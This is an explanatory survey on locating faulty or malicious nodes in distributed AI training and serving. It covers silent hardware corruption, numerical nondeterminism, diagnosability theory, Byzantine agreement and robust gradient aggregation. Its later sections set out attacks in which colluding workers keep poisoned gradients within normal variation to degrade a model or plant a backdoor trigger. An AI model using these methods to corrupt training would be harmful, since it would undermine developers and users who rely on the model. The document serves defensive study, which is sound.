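# Identifying malicious or faulty nodes in distributed AI training and inference

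## Distributed training and serving, and what it takes to name a bad node

Large AI models need more memory and computation than one machine has, so their developers spread the work over many machines. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* that training Llama 3, a language model with 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), occupied 16,384 graphics processors (GPUs) for 54 days. Each participant in the computation, whether a chip, a server or a private person's computer, is called a node. A single node that miscalculates, or whose operator cheats, can spoil the result for all the others. Identifying malicious or faulty nodes means finding out which one was responsible.

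### Training and serving on many machines

Training repeats one step a great many times. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, describe the step for a system with a main node, a trusted coordinator that hands out work and combines the answers. The main node sends the current parameters to n nodes, which in this role go by the name of workers. Each worker runs the model on its own sample of the data and computes a gradient, a list with one number for every parameter that gives how the model's error would change if that parameter rose slightly. The main node averages the gradients V₁ to Vₙ and moves the parameters a short way in the direction that lowers the error:

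new parameters = old parameters − step size × (V₁ + V₂ + … + Vₙ) / n

The next step starts from the new parameters. In many clusters, the machines exchange gradients among themselves, without a main node, until each one holds the same average.

In data parallelism, each node or group of nodes holds a copy of the model and processes different data. According to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), N workers can under ideal conditions train nearly N times as fast as one. But a large model does not fit in one GPU's memory. Pipeline parallelism therefore splits the model's layers into consecutive stages, with each node holding one stage and passing its output to the next. Tensor parallelism splits individual layers, so that several GPUs each compute part of a matrix multiplication and then combine the parts. Large training runs use all three methods together. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism*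 (Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues, 2025) puts the size of a single copy of the model at between 128 and about 2,000 GPUs.

Serving, or inference, is the use of the trained model to answer requests. A language model produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. One machine can do this alone if the model fits on it; otherwise several machines split the layers or the matrices among them, as in training. To keep the hardware busy, a server processes requests from many users together in a batch, which changes as requests arrive and finish.

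### How one wrong value spreads

Suppose three honest workers training a one-parameter model send gradients of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, which average 1.0. If a fourth worker sends −23, the average of all four becomes −5, and the parameter moves five times as far as it should, in the wrong direction. Blanchard and colleagues proved more generally that, under plain averaging, one worker that knows the others' gradients can make the average equal any target U. It does this by sending n × U minus the sum of the others' gradients, where n is the total number of workers (here 4 × −5 − 3 = −23). Changing the weights in the average does not prevent this as long as every worker keeps some weight.

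A defective chip's errors aren't aimed at a target, but the same averaging spreads them to every node. Meta (2025), which trained Llama 3, describes two common outcomes. In the first, the chip produces a NaN ("not a number", an undefined result such as zero divided by zero). Any sum that includes a NaN is also a NaN, so it spreads from one accelerator to the whole cluster and can halt training. In the second, the chip produces a wrong gradient of plausible size. The nodes exchange it as if it were correct, training appears to progress, and the effects may take weeks or months to show.

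Averaging also obscures where a fault began because one corrupted gradient contaminates the update on every worker, as Wan and colleagues note. All copies of the model then apply the same wrong update and stay identical. Comparing parameter checksums across copies therefore does not address faults that arise while a node is computing its gradient, as Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao observe in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026).

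In a pipeline, an error spreads to later stages first. If the node holding stage 3 of 8 outputs a wrong number, stages 4 to 8 compute correctly on a wrong input, and all their outputs differ from those of a healthy run. Training then sends an error signal back from the last stage to the first, so stages 1 and 2 also receive wrong values. All eight nodes now hold bad numbers, though only one is at fault. The location of the earliest difference is therefore much more useful for finding the faulty node than the number of differences.

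Many wrong values do little harm. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped chosen bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications while training small language models on one GPU. In their first experiment, only flips in the exponent, the part of a number that sets its scale, measurably worsened the model. Faults in the forward pass, the run from input to output, mostly had temporary effects. Faults in the backward pass, which computes the gradients, could raise the overall size of the gradient from about 2 to between 100 and 10¹⁹. But *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that faults in one part of the forward pass, the query and key computations with which a model relates tokens to each other, left persistent deviations in training. Both groups injected their faults, and Altenbernd and colleagues did so at rates above those of real clusters, so the results are better evidence about which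 errors matter than about how often they occur.

### Kinds of bad node

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), a standard reference, distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A fault, such as a defective circuit, causes an error, which is an incorrect internal state. A failure occurs when the service delivered to a user departs from the correct one. A fault can lie dormant for a long time, so a node that passes a test today may still be faulty.

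The simplest bad node has crashed and sends nothing. A slow node sends the right answer late, and until it arrives, other nodes may be unable to tell the slow node from a crashed one. Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), trace several impossibility results in distributed computing to this difficulty. If messages can take any length of time, other nodes can't determine whether a silent node has crashed, however long they wait.

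Silent data corruption (SDC) is harder to notice. The hardware returns a wrong result and raises no error signal. According to Meta, whether a given chip does this can depend on the data, the voltage, the temperature and the chip's age, and some chips fail their checks only after months of use. (Such faults are rare per chip but a regular nuisance in clusters of thousands.)

A node may also compute correctly on bad data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) adopts a definition in which a data-poisoned worker follows the prescribed algorithm on training data that someone has corrupted. Repeating the worker's calculation on the same data gives the same gradient, so that check would not flag it.

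The last kind of bad node is deliberately dishonest, and its operator may want to sabotage the model or merely skip the work. Researchers usually cover this case with the broader term "Byzantine", which describes a node that may send anything, including different answers to different recipients, through malice or fault. Proofs about Byzantine nodes assume the worst case, in which the s bad nodes among the n see everything the honest ones send and coordinate their answers. A method that works under this assumption also works against a broken chip, but many methods that work well inside a company's own cluster would be easy for a dishonest operator to evade.

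### Tolerating, detecting and localizing

Tolerance, detection and localization are easy to confuse. Tolerating bad nodes means getting an acceptable result despite them. If the main node in the example above took the median of −23, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 instead of the average, it would get 0.9, close to the honest 1.0, without identifying the bad node. Detection means establishing that some node has given a wrong answer, and localization means establishing which one.

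Locating a faulty node can take much longer than detecting the failure. Wan and colleagues report that on ByteDance's training clusters, failures with a clear error message take around 60 seconds to detect and 2 to 15 minutes to localize. In one case of silent data corruption, engineers needed more than eight hours of offline stress testing to find the faulty machines because the fault did not recur reliably. The search can be necessary even when a system is built to tolerate faults. Meta warns that after a NaN, training restarted from a saved copy will eventually fail again unless someone has removed the offending node.

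A localization method can miss a bad node or falsely accuse an honest, healthy one. Chandra and Toueg, in their work on crashes, named the two corresponding properties of a failure detector. Completeness requires the detector to eventually suspect every crashed process, and accuracy limits its wrong suspicions. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a detector can suspect every process or none. In the usual time-out scheme, every node regularly sends a message to show that it is running, and the detector suspects any node whose message is late. If the message then arrives, the detector stops suspecting the node and waits longer next time. The longer wait reduces false accusations but delays the detection of real crashes.

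Whether it is worse to remove a healthy node or keep a faulty one depends on the setting. When its quicker diagnostics fail, ByteDance's system deliberately evicts a whole group of machines that includes the suspect, because leaving thousands of GPUs idle costs more than setting aside a few healthy machines. A network of strangers who expect credit for their contributions could hardly evict healthy participants this way.

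### Three kinds of evidence

The most direct evidence of a bad node is disagreement between nodes that have done the same work. Suppose nodes A and B perform the same calculation, and A returns 412 while B returns 415. At least one of them is wrong, but the two answers don't show which. Node C then repeats the calculation and returns 412. If at most one of the three is wrong, it must be B. If two may be wrong, B could be right, because A and C may have the same defect or have colluded to return the same false answer. The number of nodes that receive the same piece of work is the replication factor. In this example, detection required a replication factor of two and localization required three, with a matching increase in computation. Between 1967 and 1982, theorists established how the required replication factor grows with s.

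Another kind of evidence, which requires no repeated work, is deviation from the other workers. Workers in data parallelism process different data and so send different gradients, but honest gradients tend to resemble each other. A value of −23 stands out beside 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, but a false value of 1.3 would not. Real hardware faults may well be this hard to spot. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) examined fifteen nodes that had failed a cloud provider's health tests. In the worst training step on the worst node, the error was about 5 percent of the size of the true gradient. Deviation can also cast suspicion on an honest worker that happens to hold unusual data.

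The remaining kind is the failure of an arithmetic check, a relation that any correct answer must satisfy. Suppose a node multiplies the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the vector (5, 6). The correct result is (17, 39), whose entries add up to 56. Adding the rows first gives (4, 6), and multiplying that by (5, 6) gives the same total, 20 + 36 = 56. If the node returns (17, 40), the entries add up to 57, which reveals the error without repeating the full multiplication. Such a check directly identifies the node that did the work. A single sum misses errors that cancel, such as (18, 38). Altenbernd and colleagues add that the method does not readily extend to the non-linear operations in a model, because suitable relations for them are difficult or impossible to find.

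### Why honest machines disagree

Comparing answers would be simple if all honest, healthy machines gave the same one. Often they do not, because computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits, and round after every addition. The order of addition then affects the result. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives an extreme case:

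(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

On the left, 0.1 vanishes in the rounding when it meets the huge number. On the right, the huge numbers cancel first.

The order of addition can change the result even with ordinary numbers, especially in BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. In BF16, the next number above 1.0 is 1.0078125. Adding the two small numbers first gives about 0.0043, which is just over half of that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078125. Adding 0.0016 to 1.0 first rounds back down to 1.0, and so does then adding 0.0027. Two machines that add in different orders can therefore get different results even though both follow the rules of the format, which cannot represent the exact answer, 1.0043.

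The way a GPU splits long sums into pieces varies. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) lists changes in the batch, the choice of software routine and the routine's settings among the causes, and cites earlier evidence that the number of GPUs matters as well. The matrix units in successive generations of NVIDIA chips also treat intermediate digits differently, in ways NVIDIA has not officially documented, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026).

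Thinking Machines Lab argues that a language model's forward pass can give different results for the same input because the number of other users' requests in the batch changes on a busy server. Yuan and colleagues repeat a common alternative explanation, that a GPU's parallel threads finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab has the better evidence, since the same matrix multiplication, run 1,000 times on one GPU, gave identical bits every time. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) supports its view, having found truly random ordering only in a few specialised routines. This matters for checking a node's work because a checker can record and reproduce the software and batch shape.

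Tiny numerical differences can change the text a model generates. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how they pass from layer to layer and from token to token until the model picks a different word. In one pair of runs by Yuan and colleagues, the first gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent; the second gave "have" 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent. The model always chose the likelier token, so the two answers diverged at that word. Across twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, one 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Calculating in 32 bits removed nearly all of the variation.

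One remedy is to fix the order of every operation. Ma and colleagues did this with a compiler and confirmed that all their healthy nodes then produced identical results, so they could attribute any remaining difference to faulty hardware. The same approach works for serving when the model, software and device are all fixed, as *DiFR* (2025) explains, but real providers run different GPUs and their own custom software. A checker must then allow some margin of difference. Too narrow a margin falsely accuses honest nodes that use another brand of chip, and too wide a margin lets a dishonest node keep its changes within it.

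## 1967 to 1982: when machines that test one another can name the faulty ones

The theory of locating faulty machines began with computers that had no reliable outside inspector. In their 1966 report *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, which became a journal paper in 1967, Preparata, Metze and Chien expected the next generation of computers to consist of chips that could test each other. A chip that tests another may itself be defective, so they worked out how many faulty nodes such a system can still identify.

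### A test is only as good as the tester

In their model, some nodes test others, and each test ends in a pass or a fail. A healthy tester always gives the correct verdict, but a faulty one may give either verdict, whatever the state of the node it tests. The set of all verdicts is called the syndrome. An analyst has to identify the faulty nodes from the syndrome, knowing only that at most s of the n nodes are faulty.

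Five nodes can test one another in a ring, where A tests B, B tests C, C tests D, D tests E and E tests A. If only A is faulty, then B, C and D each return a pass, E returns a fail, and A could return either. Starting from B, the results are pass, pass, pass, fail. If at most one node is faulty, the node that receives the fail after three passes must be faulty.

The model assumes that faults are permanent and that a healthy tester catches every one. This is optimistic for AI hardware, where a healthy tester could easily pass a machine whose fault comes and goes, as in the ByteDance case.

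### Why four nodes cannot expose two

Suppose that four nodes all test each other and that up to two may be faulty. A and B pass each other and fail C and D, while C and D pass each other and fail A and B. If C and D are the faulty pair, all the verdicts from A and B are correct and all those from C and D are false. The same twelve verdicts are equally consistent with A and B being the faulty pair, so they can't show which pair is faulty. Repeating the tests doesn't help, because the faulty nodes can return the same verdicts again.

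The symmetry exists whenever n ≤ 2s, because the nodes can then be split into two groups of at most s, and either group could be faulty. Identifying up to s faulty nodes therefore requires n ≥ 2s + 1.

A fifth node, E, removes the ambiguity. A and B must be in the same state, because if either is healthy, its pass for the other is correct. The same is true of C and D. Since the two pairs fail each other, one pair must be faulty. At most two nodes can be faulty, so E is healthy, and the pair it fails is the faulty one.

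Preparata and colleagues proved that 2s + 1 nodes are always enough to identify up to s faulty ones if every node tests every other. The analyst looks for a group of at least s + 1 nodes that all pass each other. Such a group exists because at least s + 1 nodes are healthy. Its members must be either all healthy or all faulty, and there are too many of them to all be faulty, so their test results for the remaining nodes are correct.

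The bound applies only when the analyst cannot trust any single node, so it does not limit a main node that can redo the work itself. It also applies only if one dishonest operator cannot join under many names.

### Which nodes must test which

Having every node test every other takes many tests, and Preparata and colleagues also asked how few would be enough. They showed that if up to s nodes may be faulty, every node needs at least s testers. With fewer, all of a node's testers may be faulty, and their results can't be used to tell whether the node is faulty too. A design that needs fewer tests arranges 2s + 1 nodes in a circle and has each one test the next s. For s = 2, this takes 10 tests instead of 20.

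These two conditions, n ≥ 2s + 1 and at least s testers per node, are necessary. Hakimi and Amin (1974) proved in *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems* that they are also sufficient if no two nodes test each other, as in the circular design.

When nodes test each other, diagnosis can fail even if both conditions hold. Suppose A, B and C all test each other, D, E and F do the same, and no tests connect the two groups. Each of the six nodes has two testers, so both conditions hold for s = 2. If A and B pass each other and fail C, while C fails both of them, then either C is faulty or A and B are, and the tests among D, E and F can't show which.

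*The g-good neighbor conditional diagnosability of locally exchanged twisted cubes* (2018) restates a criterion from Dahbura and Masson that covers every case. For any two different sets of up to s suspects, some node outside both sets must test a node that belongs to only one of them. The example fails for the sets {C} and {A, B}, because D, E and F test none of those three nodes. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020) gives a version that counts nodes. It keeps the two original conditions and adds that, for every p from 0 to s − 1, any group of n − 2s + p nodes must test more than p nodes outside the group. With p = 1, D, E and F would have to test at least two outside nodes.

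Dahbura and Masson's algorithm finds the faulty nodes from the verdicts quickly, in a number of steps that grows as the number of nodes to the power 2.5, according to a survey by Thulasiraman and Su in *Diagnosis in a Network of Processors*. Mathematicians still use the 1967 model to study particular network shapes, as in *The cyclic diagnosability of Cayley graphs generated by transposition triangle-free unicyclic graphs* (2026). The paper also covers a later variant in which a node tests two neighbours at once by comparing their answers to the same task.

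### Naming every fault, or repairing one and testing again

Identifying every faulty node from one set of tests is harder than identifying at least one, repairing it and testing again. In the five-node ring, suppose E fails A and every other verdict is a pass. A must be faulty. If A were sound, E would be faulty for failing it, D for passing E, and C for passing D, which would exceed the limit of two faulty nodes. The results don't settle whether B is faulty too, because a faulty B could have passed C regardless of C's condition. If any nodes in the ring are faulty, one round of tests is always enough to identify at least one of them, but it may not identify both.

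Repairing in rounds still requires n ≥ 2s + 1, but it needs far fewer tests than naming all the faults at once. For 14 nodes with up to six faults, Preparata and colleagues give a design that uses 24 tests instead of at least 84. Each node tests the next in a ring, and ten extra tests give one chosen node eleven testers in total. If seven or more testers fail the chosen node, it is faulty, because otherwise those testers would all be faulty, exceeding the limit of six. If five or fewer fail it, it is healthy, because otherwise the node and at least six testers would be faulty. If exactly six fail it, the node and its testers include six faults whether or not the node itself is faulty, so the other two nodes are healthy. Starting from a healthy node, the analyst follows the ring to the first failed test, which identifies a faulty node. Without the ten extra tests, the ring would need at least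 17 nodes to guarantee this.

The gap widens in large networks where each node can test only a few neighbours. *On diagnosability of large multiprocessor networks* (Ahlswede and Aydinian, 2007) notes that the number of faults that can be identified at once never exceeds the smallest number of neighbours any node has. In a square grid of 10,000 nodes, that limit is two, because each corner node has only two neighbours. With repair between rounds, any connected network of N nodes can handle at least 2√N − 3 faults (rounded up), which is 197 for the grid. This takes longer, and it assumes that no new fault appears before the last round ends.

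Another way to handle more faults is to accept some false accusations. In one variant that Thulasiraman and Su describe, when up to s nodes are faulty, the analyst only has to find a group of s nodes that contains all of them, and the group may include healthy nodes. This can double the number of faults that a given density of tests can handle. ByteDance makes a similar tradeoff when it evicts a whole group of machines to remove one faulty machine.

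### The same limit in error-correcting codes

The number 2s + 1 also appears in coding theory, where each node returns an answer instead of a verdict on its neighbours. A code is a set of permitted sequences of n symbols, and its distance d is the smallest number of positions in which two permitted sequences differ. Fewer than d wrong symbols cannot turn one permitted sequence into another, so the receiver always detects them. If d is at least 2s + 1 and at most s symbols are wrong, the received sequence is closer to the original than to any other permitted one, so the receiver can recover the original and see which positions changed.

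If five nodes all compute the same yes-or-no answer, the only permitted sequences are 00000 and 11111, so the distance d is 5. Comparing the answers can detect up to four wrong ones and locate up to two. In general, n copies have distance n, so detecting up to s wrong answers takes s + 1 copies and locating them takes 2s + 1.

Codes can require fewer answers than copies when the main node needs more than one result. Suppose it wants two numbers, a and b, and asks four nodes for a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b and a + 4b, one from each. For a = 1 and b = 2, the correct answers are 3, 5, 7 and 9, which lie on a straight line. Two different lines agree in at most one of the four places, so d is 3 and the main node can locate one wrong answer. If the third node returns 8, the main node can identify it as the wrong answer because the other three lie on a line that misses it. Giving each number to three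 nodes would have taken six answers instead of four.

The main node can also locate fewer errors in order to detect more. With distance 5, it can locate two errors, or locate one and detect up to three. Thulasiraman and Su report the same kind of tradeoff for nodes that test each other. A scheme by Vaidya and Pradhan can locate slightly fewer faults but detect many more.

### Agreement without a trusted coordinator

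Thulasiraman and Su point out that most diagnosis algorithms of this family run on one highly reliable supervisor. A faulty node can give the supervisor a false verdict. Without a supervisor, it can also give different verdicts to different nodes, which makes the problem harder. In 1982 Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease presented this harder problem as a story about Byzantine generals, from which the term "Byzantine node" comes. One node sends a value to the others. All honest nodes must settle on the same value, which must be the sender's if the sender is honest. Without signatures, this is possible only if fewer than a third of the nodes are faulty (n > 3s).

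A system of three nodes, one of which may be bad, shows why. A sends a value to B and C, which then tell each other what they received. B has received 1 from A, but C reports having received 0. If C is bad and has misreported, A is honest and B must settle on 1. But A may instead be bad and have sent two different values. B sees the same messages in both cases, so it must settle on 1 in both. By the same reasoning, C, which has received 0 and is told that B received 1, must settle on 0. If A is the bad node, the two honest nodes therefore end up with different values. Further rounds of messages don't help because the bad node can keep sending messages that fit both cases. The same argument applies to any larger system with n ≤ 3s, with three groups of at most s nodes in place of A, B and C. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (Aspnes, 2020) presents an algorithm that works with one more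 node, n = 3s + 1.

This argument fails if nodes use digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the signer can produce. C can no longer falsely claim that A sent a 0, because it would have to show A's signature. If A signed both values, B and C can exchange the two messages, conclude that A is bad and use a default value. Three nodes can then tolerate one bad node, if messages arrive within a known time.

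If delays are unpredictable, n > 3s is again required, even with signatures. A node can't wait for more than n − s replies, since the s bad nodes may never answer. Two sets of n − s nodes have at least n − 2s members in common. This overlap must contain an honest node to rule out conflicting decisions, so n − 2s must exceed s.

Machines can agree on a value without identifying which of them is faulty. Suppose messages are unsigned, and A sends 1 to B and C but 0 to D. The three recipients then report to each other what they received. Each has two 1s and one 0, so all three settle on 1 by majority, but B cannot determine whether A sent D a different value or D misreported. D can infer that A is faulty, because B and C can't both be faulty if only one machine is (s = 1), though it can't prove this to B.

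Nodes that can test each other may do better. Thulasiraman and Su cover a distributed version of the 1967 method in which a node accepts reports only from neighbours it has tested and passed. Every healthy node then reaches the correct diagnosis if each node has s + 1 testers, one more than before.

### Proof of guilt after an agreement has failed

An agreement protocol designed to tolerate t bad nodes guarantees nothing once there are more than t. In *BFT Protocol Forensics*, Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2020) asked whether the messages left behind can still prove which nodes were bad to an outsider who makes no assumption about how many are honest.

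In a common design for n = 3t + 1 nodes, a node accepts a value once it holds signed votes for it from 2t + 1 nodes. With 100 nodes and t = 33, that is 67 signatures. If two honest nodes accept different values in the same round, their two sets of 67 signatures must have at least 34 signers in common. Each of those signers voted twice where the rules allow one vote, so the signatures can be used to identify at least t + 1 faulty nodes.

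When nodes reach conflicting decisions in different rounds, the evidence is subtler. In PBFT, a classic protocol, a node that has committed to a value must report that commitment to the next round's leader. Bad nodes can instead report an older commitment, which frees the honest nodes to vote for something else. The culprits are the nodes that signed both the original vote and the later, outdated report. One honest node's records are enough to complete the proof, as long as no more than 2t nodes are bad.

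Small changes to a protocol can destroy this evidence without affecting how the protocol normally runs. One version of PBFT replaces some signatures with codes made from a key that the sender and receiver share. The receiver can check such a code but could also have forged it, so it proves nothing to anyone else, and Sheng and colleagues show that the messages cannot prove that any particular node was at fault. They reach the same result for Algorand, a blockchain protocol in which bad nodes can cause a split by withholding votes, because an outsider cannot distinguish an honest node that never received a vote from a bad one that pretends it didn't. In another protocol, HotStuff, the number of provable culprits falls from t + 1 to one if votes omit a reference to the earlier round on which a proposal relies.

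Protocols that rely on known message delays can work with n = 2t + 1 nodes, about a third fewer than 3t + 1, but then the messages can never be used to prove more than one node faulty. Suppose there are two groups of t nodes and one extra node. Each group claims that the other was silent, while the extra node took part in both groups' decisions. Only the extra node has signed contradictory messages, so only it can be proved faulty.

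*CFT-Forensics* (2023) extends the idea to protocols built only to survive crashes, such as Raft and Paxos, in which a single Byzantine node can mislead the others. It adds records that let an auditor identify at least one Byzantine node, with proof, after a conflict.

This kind of proof exists only when a node's own messages show that it broke a rule. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that slow service and censorship leave no such evidence. The limitation is even greater in AI training, because a signature on a gradient proves who sent it but not that it was computed correctly.

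### When the evidence fits several culprits

*Communication with Adversarial Users* (Cai, Deppe and Sangwan, 2026) surveys the same ambiguity in information theory. In one setting, two users send messages over a shared noisy channel, and one of them may cheat. The receiver must either recover the honest user's message or name the cheat. This is impossible with fixed codes if the channel is "spoofable", which roughly means that one user can cheat by producing signals that fit equally well with the other user being the cheat. If the channel is not spoofable, both users can communicate at a positive rate.

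In another result from the survey, a receiver wants to compute a function of observations reported by users, up to s of whom may collude. The receiver knows how honest observations are statistically related and considers every set of at most s users whose false reports could explain the data. It can safely name any user who belongs to all of these sets. If there is no such user, it must still be able to compute the function, which is possible exactly when all the competing explanations give the same value.

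For example, suppose two thermometers in the same room report 12 and 15 degrees, and one of them may be wrong. The receiver can't tell which, but it can tell that the room is above freezing. If the reports are 5 and −3, it can't tell whether the room is above freezing or which thermometer is wrong, so two thermometers do not meet the condition. A third thermometer reporting 5 would show that the −3 is wrong, which matches the requirement of 2s + 1.

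After naming a bad user, the receiver can exclude it and start again with n − 1 users, of whom at most s − 1 are bad, much as in repair and retesting. This can be hard, because most of the proofs rely on exhaustive checks that would often take too much computation. The open problems Cai and colleagues list include finding efficient methods against colluding users and handling adversaries that learn from earlier transmissions.

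## From 2017: flagging contributors whose gradients look unusual

The diagnosis methods of 1967 to 1982 need nodes that test each other or repeat each other's work. Blanchard and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that data parallelism would be pointless if every worker had to process the same data. They proposed instead comparing the gradients that workers already send. This assumes that honest workers draw their samples from the same data, so that their gradients scatter around the true one.

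### Krum

Two bad workers can together defeat a rule that picks the gradient with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others, although one alone can't. Suppose five honest workers training a one-parameter model send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.6, and two bad workers send −125.5 and −20. The −125.5 pulls the average of all seven to −20, exactly the value the other bad worker sends. The rule picks −20 because no point has a smaller sum of squared distances than the average.

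Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, ignores distant gradients when scoring a worker. The score is the sum of the squared distances from the worker's gradient to the n − s − 2 nearest gradients, and the main node uses the gradient with the lowest score. In the example, n is 7 and s is 2, so only the three nearest count. The worker that sent 1.0 has the lowest score, 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.09. The worker that sent −20 scores about 1,310.

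Krum requires n > 2s + 2, so it needs at least seven workers to tolerate two bad ones, compared with five in the 1967 theory. It guarantees that the chosen gradient will, on average, point in roughly the same direction as the true one. Krum may well choose a bad worker's gradient, and the proof only limits how far off that gradient can be. The guarantee also requires the honest gradients to be fairly accurate. With seven workers, two of them bad, the true gradient must be more than seven times as large as the typical error in an honest worker's estimate. Larger samples reduce this error, but a worker must process four times as much data to halve it.

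Other rules treat each parameter separately. The median takes the middle value, and one common form of the trimmed mean drops the s largest and s smallest values and averages the rest. This addresses a weakness in Krum, which can miss a large error in a single parameter if the worker's whole gradient stays close to the others. Bulyan uses Krum to select candidates and averages them with a trimmed mean, but it needs at least 4s + 3 workers.

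The median can be wrong even when most workers are honest. In an example from *Fall of Empires* (2019), three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two bad ones send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, so the parameter moves the wrong way. The same paper describes an attack on Krum in which every bad worker sends the same small multiple of the honest average, with its sign reversed. These copies get low scores because there is no distance between them, and if the honest gradients are far enough apart, Krum picks one of the copies.

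### Why an outlier is not a culprit

Krum discards six of the seven gradients in the example, and at least four of those six come from honest workers. The trimmed mean drops values even when every worker is honest. Neither rule identifies which workers are malicious, and a main node that excluded every worker whose values were discarded would soon run out of workers.

It could instead flag only the worker with the highest score. This works when the bad workers send −125.5 and −20. But if they both send 0.85, each scores 0.005, the lowest of all, and Krum uses 0.85 although the honest average is 1.1. The honest worker that sent 1.6 then has the highest score, 1.01, and is flagged.

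Honest workers produce such outliers by chance at every step. If their values for a parameter follow a normal distribution, about 4.6 percent lie more than two standard deviations from the mean. With 50 honest workers, that is two or three workers for each parameter, usually different ones at the next step. A large model has billions of parameters, so every honest worker is an outlier for a great many of them.

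### Attackers who stay within normal variation

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed how attackers can hide in the normal variation between honest workers' gradients. Earlier defences had assumed that doing damage takes large changes, but this attack makes small changes to every parameter, in a consistent direction. The attackers don't need to see the honest workers' gradients, because they can estimate the mean and standard deviation for each parameter by doing their own assigned work honestly. Every bad worker then sends the mean plus z standard deviations, where z is the largest shift at which enough honest workers are likely to lie even further from the mean.

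Take 50 workers of which 24 are bad. A majority is 26, so the attackers need two honest workers to lie beyond the value they send. Call this number h, and let Φ(z) be the share of a normal distribution that lies below the mean plus z standard deviations. Then:

h = 26 − 24 = 2

Φ(z) = (n − s − h) / (n − s) = 24/26 ≈ 0.923, which gives z ≈ 1.43

With 24 identical values and two honest ones beyond them, 26 of the 50 values are at or past the attackers' value, which makes it the median. The trimmed mean that Baruch and colleagues analysed keeps the n − 2s values nearest the median. Here that leaves two, and both can come from attackers. (Krum's own condition allows only 23 bad workers out of 50.)

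*Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) gives the formula in this form. The first version of Baruch and colleagues' paper divided by all 50 workers instead of the 26 honest ones and got 1.75. Dividing by 26 makes more sense, because only the honest workers' values vary at random.

Much smaller shifts can also do harm. When Baruch and colleagues shifted every worker's parameters by half a standard deviation, the accuracy of a small network on CIFAR10, a set of small colour images, fell from 59.6 to 28.4 percent. In a more realistic test, a fifth of the workers were bad and shifted their parameters by one standard deviation. Accuracy fell by 45 percent of its original value with the trimmed mean, 52 percent with Bulyan and 66 percent with Krum, but only 28 percent with plain averaging. Averaging dilutes the shift, whereas Krum may use a bad worker's parameters unchanged. Even when only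 5 percent of the workers were bad, accuracy with Krum fell by a third. Plain averaging is still unsafe, because a single worker can move the average to any value.

The attackers can also use the same range to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model misbehave on inputs they choose. In one experiment, 12 of 51 workers trained a handwritten-digit model to read any image with a bright square in the corner as a zero. They kept every parameter within 0.2 standard deviations of the mean. Under Krum, Bulyan and the trimmed mean, the finished model read these images as zeros almost every time. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one percentage point, so the main node would have had little reason to look for a culprit.

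The networks were small and the tasks simple, as one NeurIPS 2019 reviewer of *A Little Is Enough* complained. Another reviewer thought the main lesson was that honest workers' gradients may vary too much for statistical defences to work at all. That seems right, because the more honest gradients vary, the more an attacker can alter its own without being detected. The reviews also mention DRACO, a 2018 method that gives several workers the same work and so doesn't depend on how honest gradients vary.

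### Adding up the evidence over many steps

All the defences that Baruch and colleagues defeated check each step separately, but the attack is easier to detect over many steps. An honest worker's random deviations point in different directions and partly cancel, while an attacker who always shifts a parameter the same way builds up a total. After 100 steps at 1.43 standard deviations each, the attacker's total is 143 standard deviations, while an honest worker's is typically about 10, the square root of 100. The main node doesn't have the true mean to compare against, but if most workers are honest, most of the totals lie close together and the attackers' totals lie far from them.

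Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues based their SafeguardSGD method on this idea (*Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, 2020). It adds up each worker's gradients over a window of steps and excludes a worker when its total is too far from those of the majority. They proved a bound on the number of training steps that roughly matches the best known bounds for training without bad workers. In their experiments on deep networks, it was the first method to withstand two then-recent attacks.

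In FLDetector, which Zhang, Cao, Jia and Gong published in 2022, the main node predicts each participant's next update from that participant's earlier ones. It flags the participant if the updates it sends differ from the predictions over several steps. This can expose an attacker who invents updates without training, because invented updates don't respond to changes in the model as real ones do. SENTINEL, a later method for pipeline parallelism, tests activations (the outputs of a node's layers) instead of updates.

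A main node can also summarize each worker's record as a reputation score. Suppose a step counts as 1 if the worker's gradient looks normal and 0 if it looks suspicious, and the new reputation is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the latest result. A worker that starts at 1 and then attacks at every step falls below 0.5 after seven steps. An honest worker that looks suspicious in one step out of twenty stays near 0.95. But an attacker who knows the rule can misbehave in every third step and never fall below 0.6. The score limits how often such an attacker can do damage, but it may not reveal who the attacker is.

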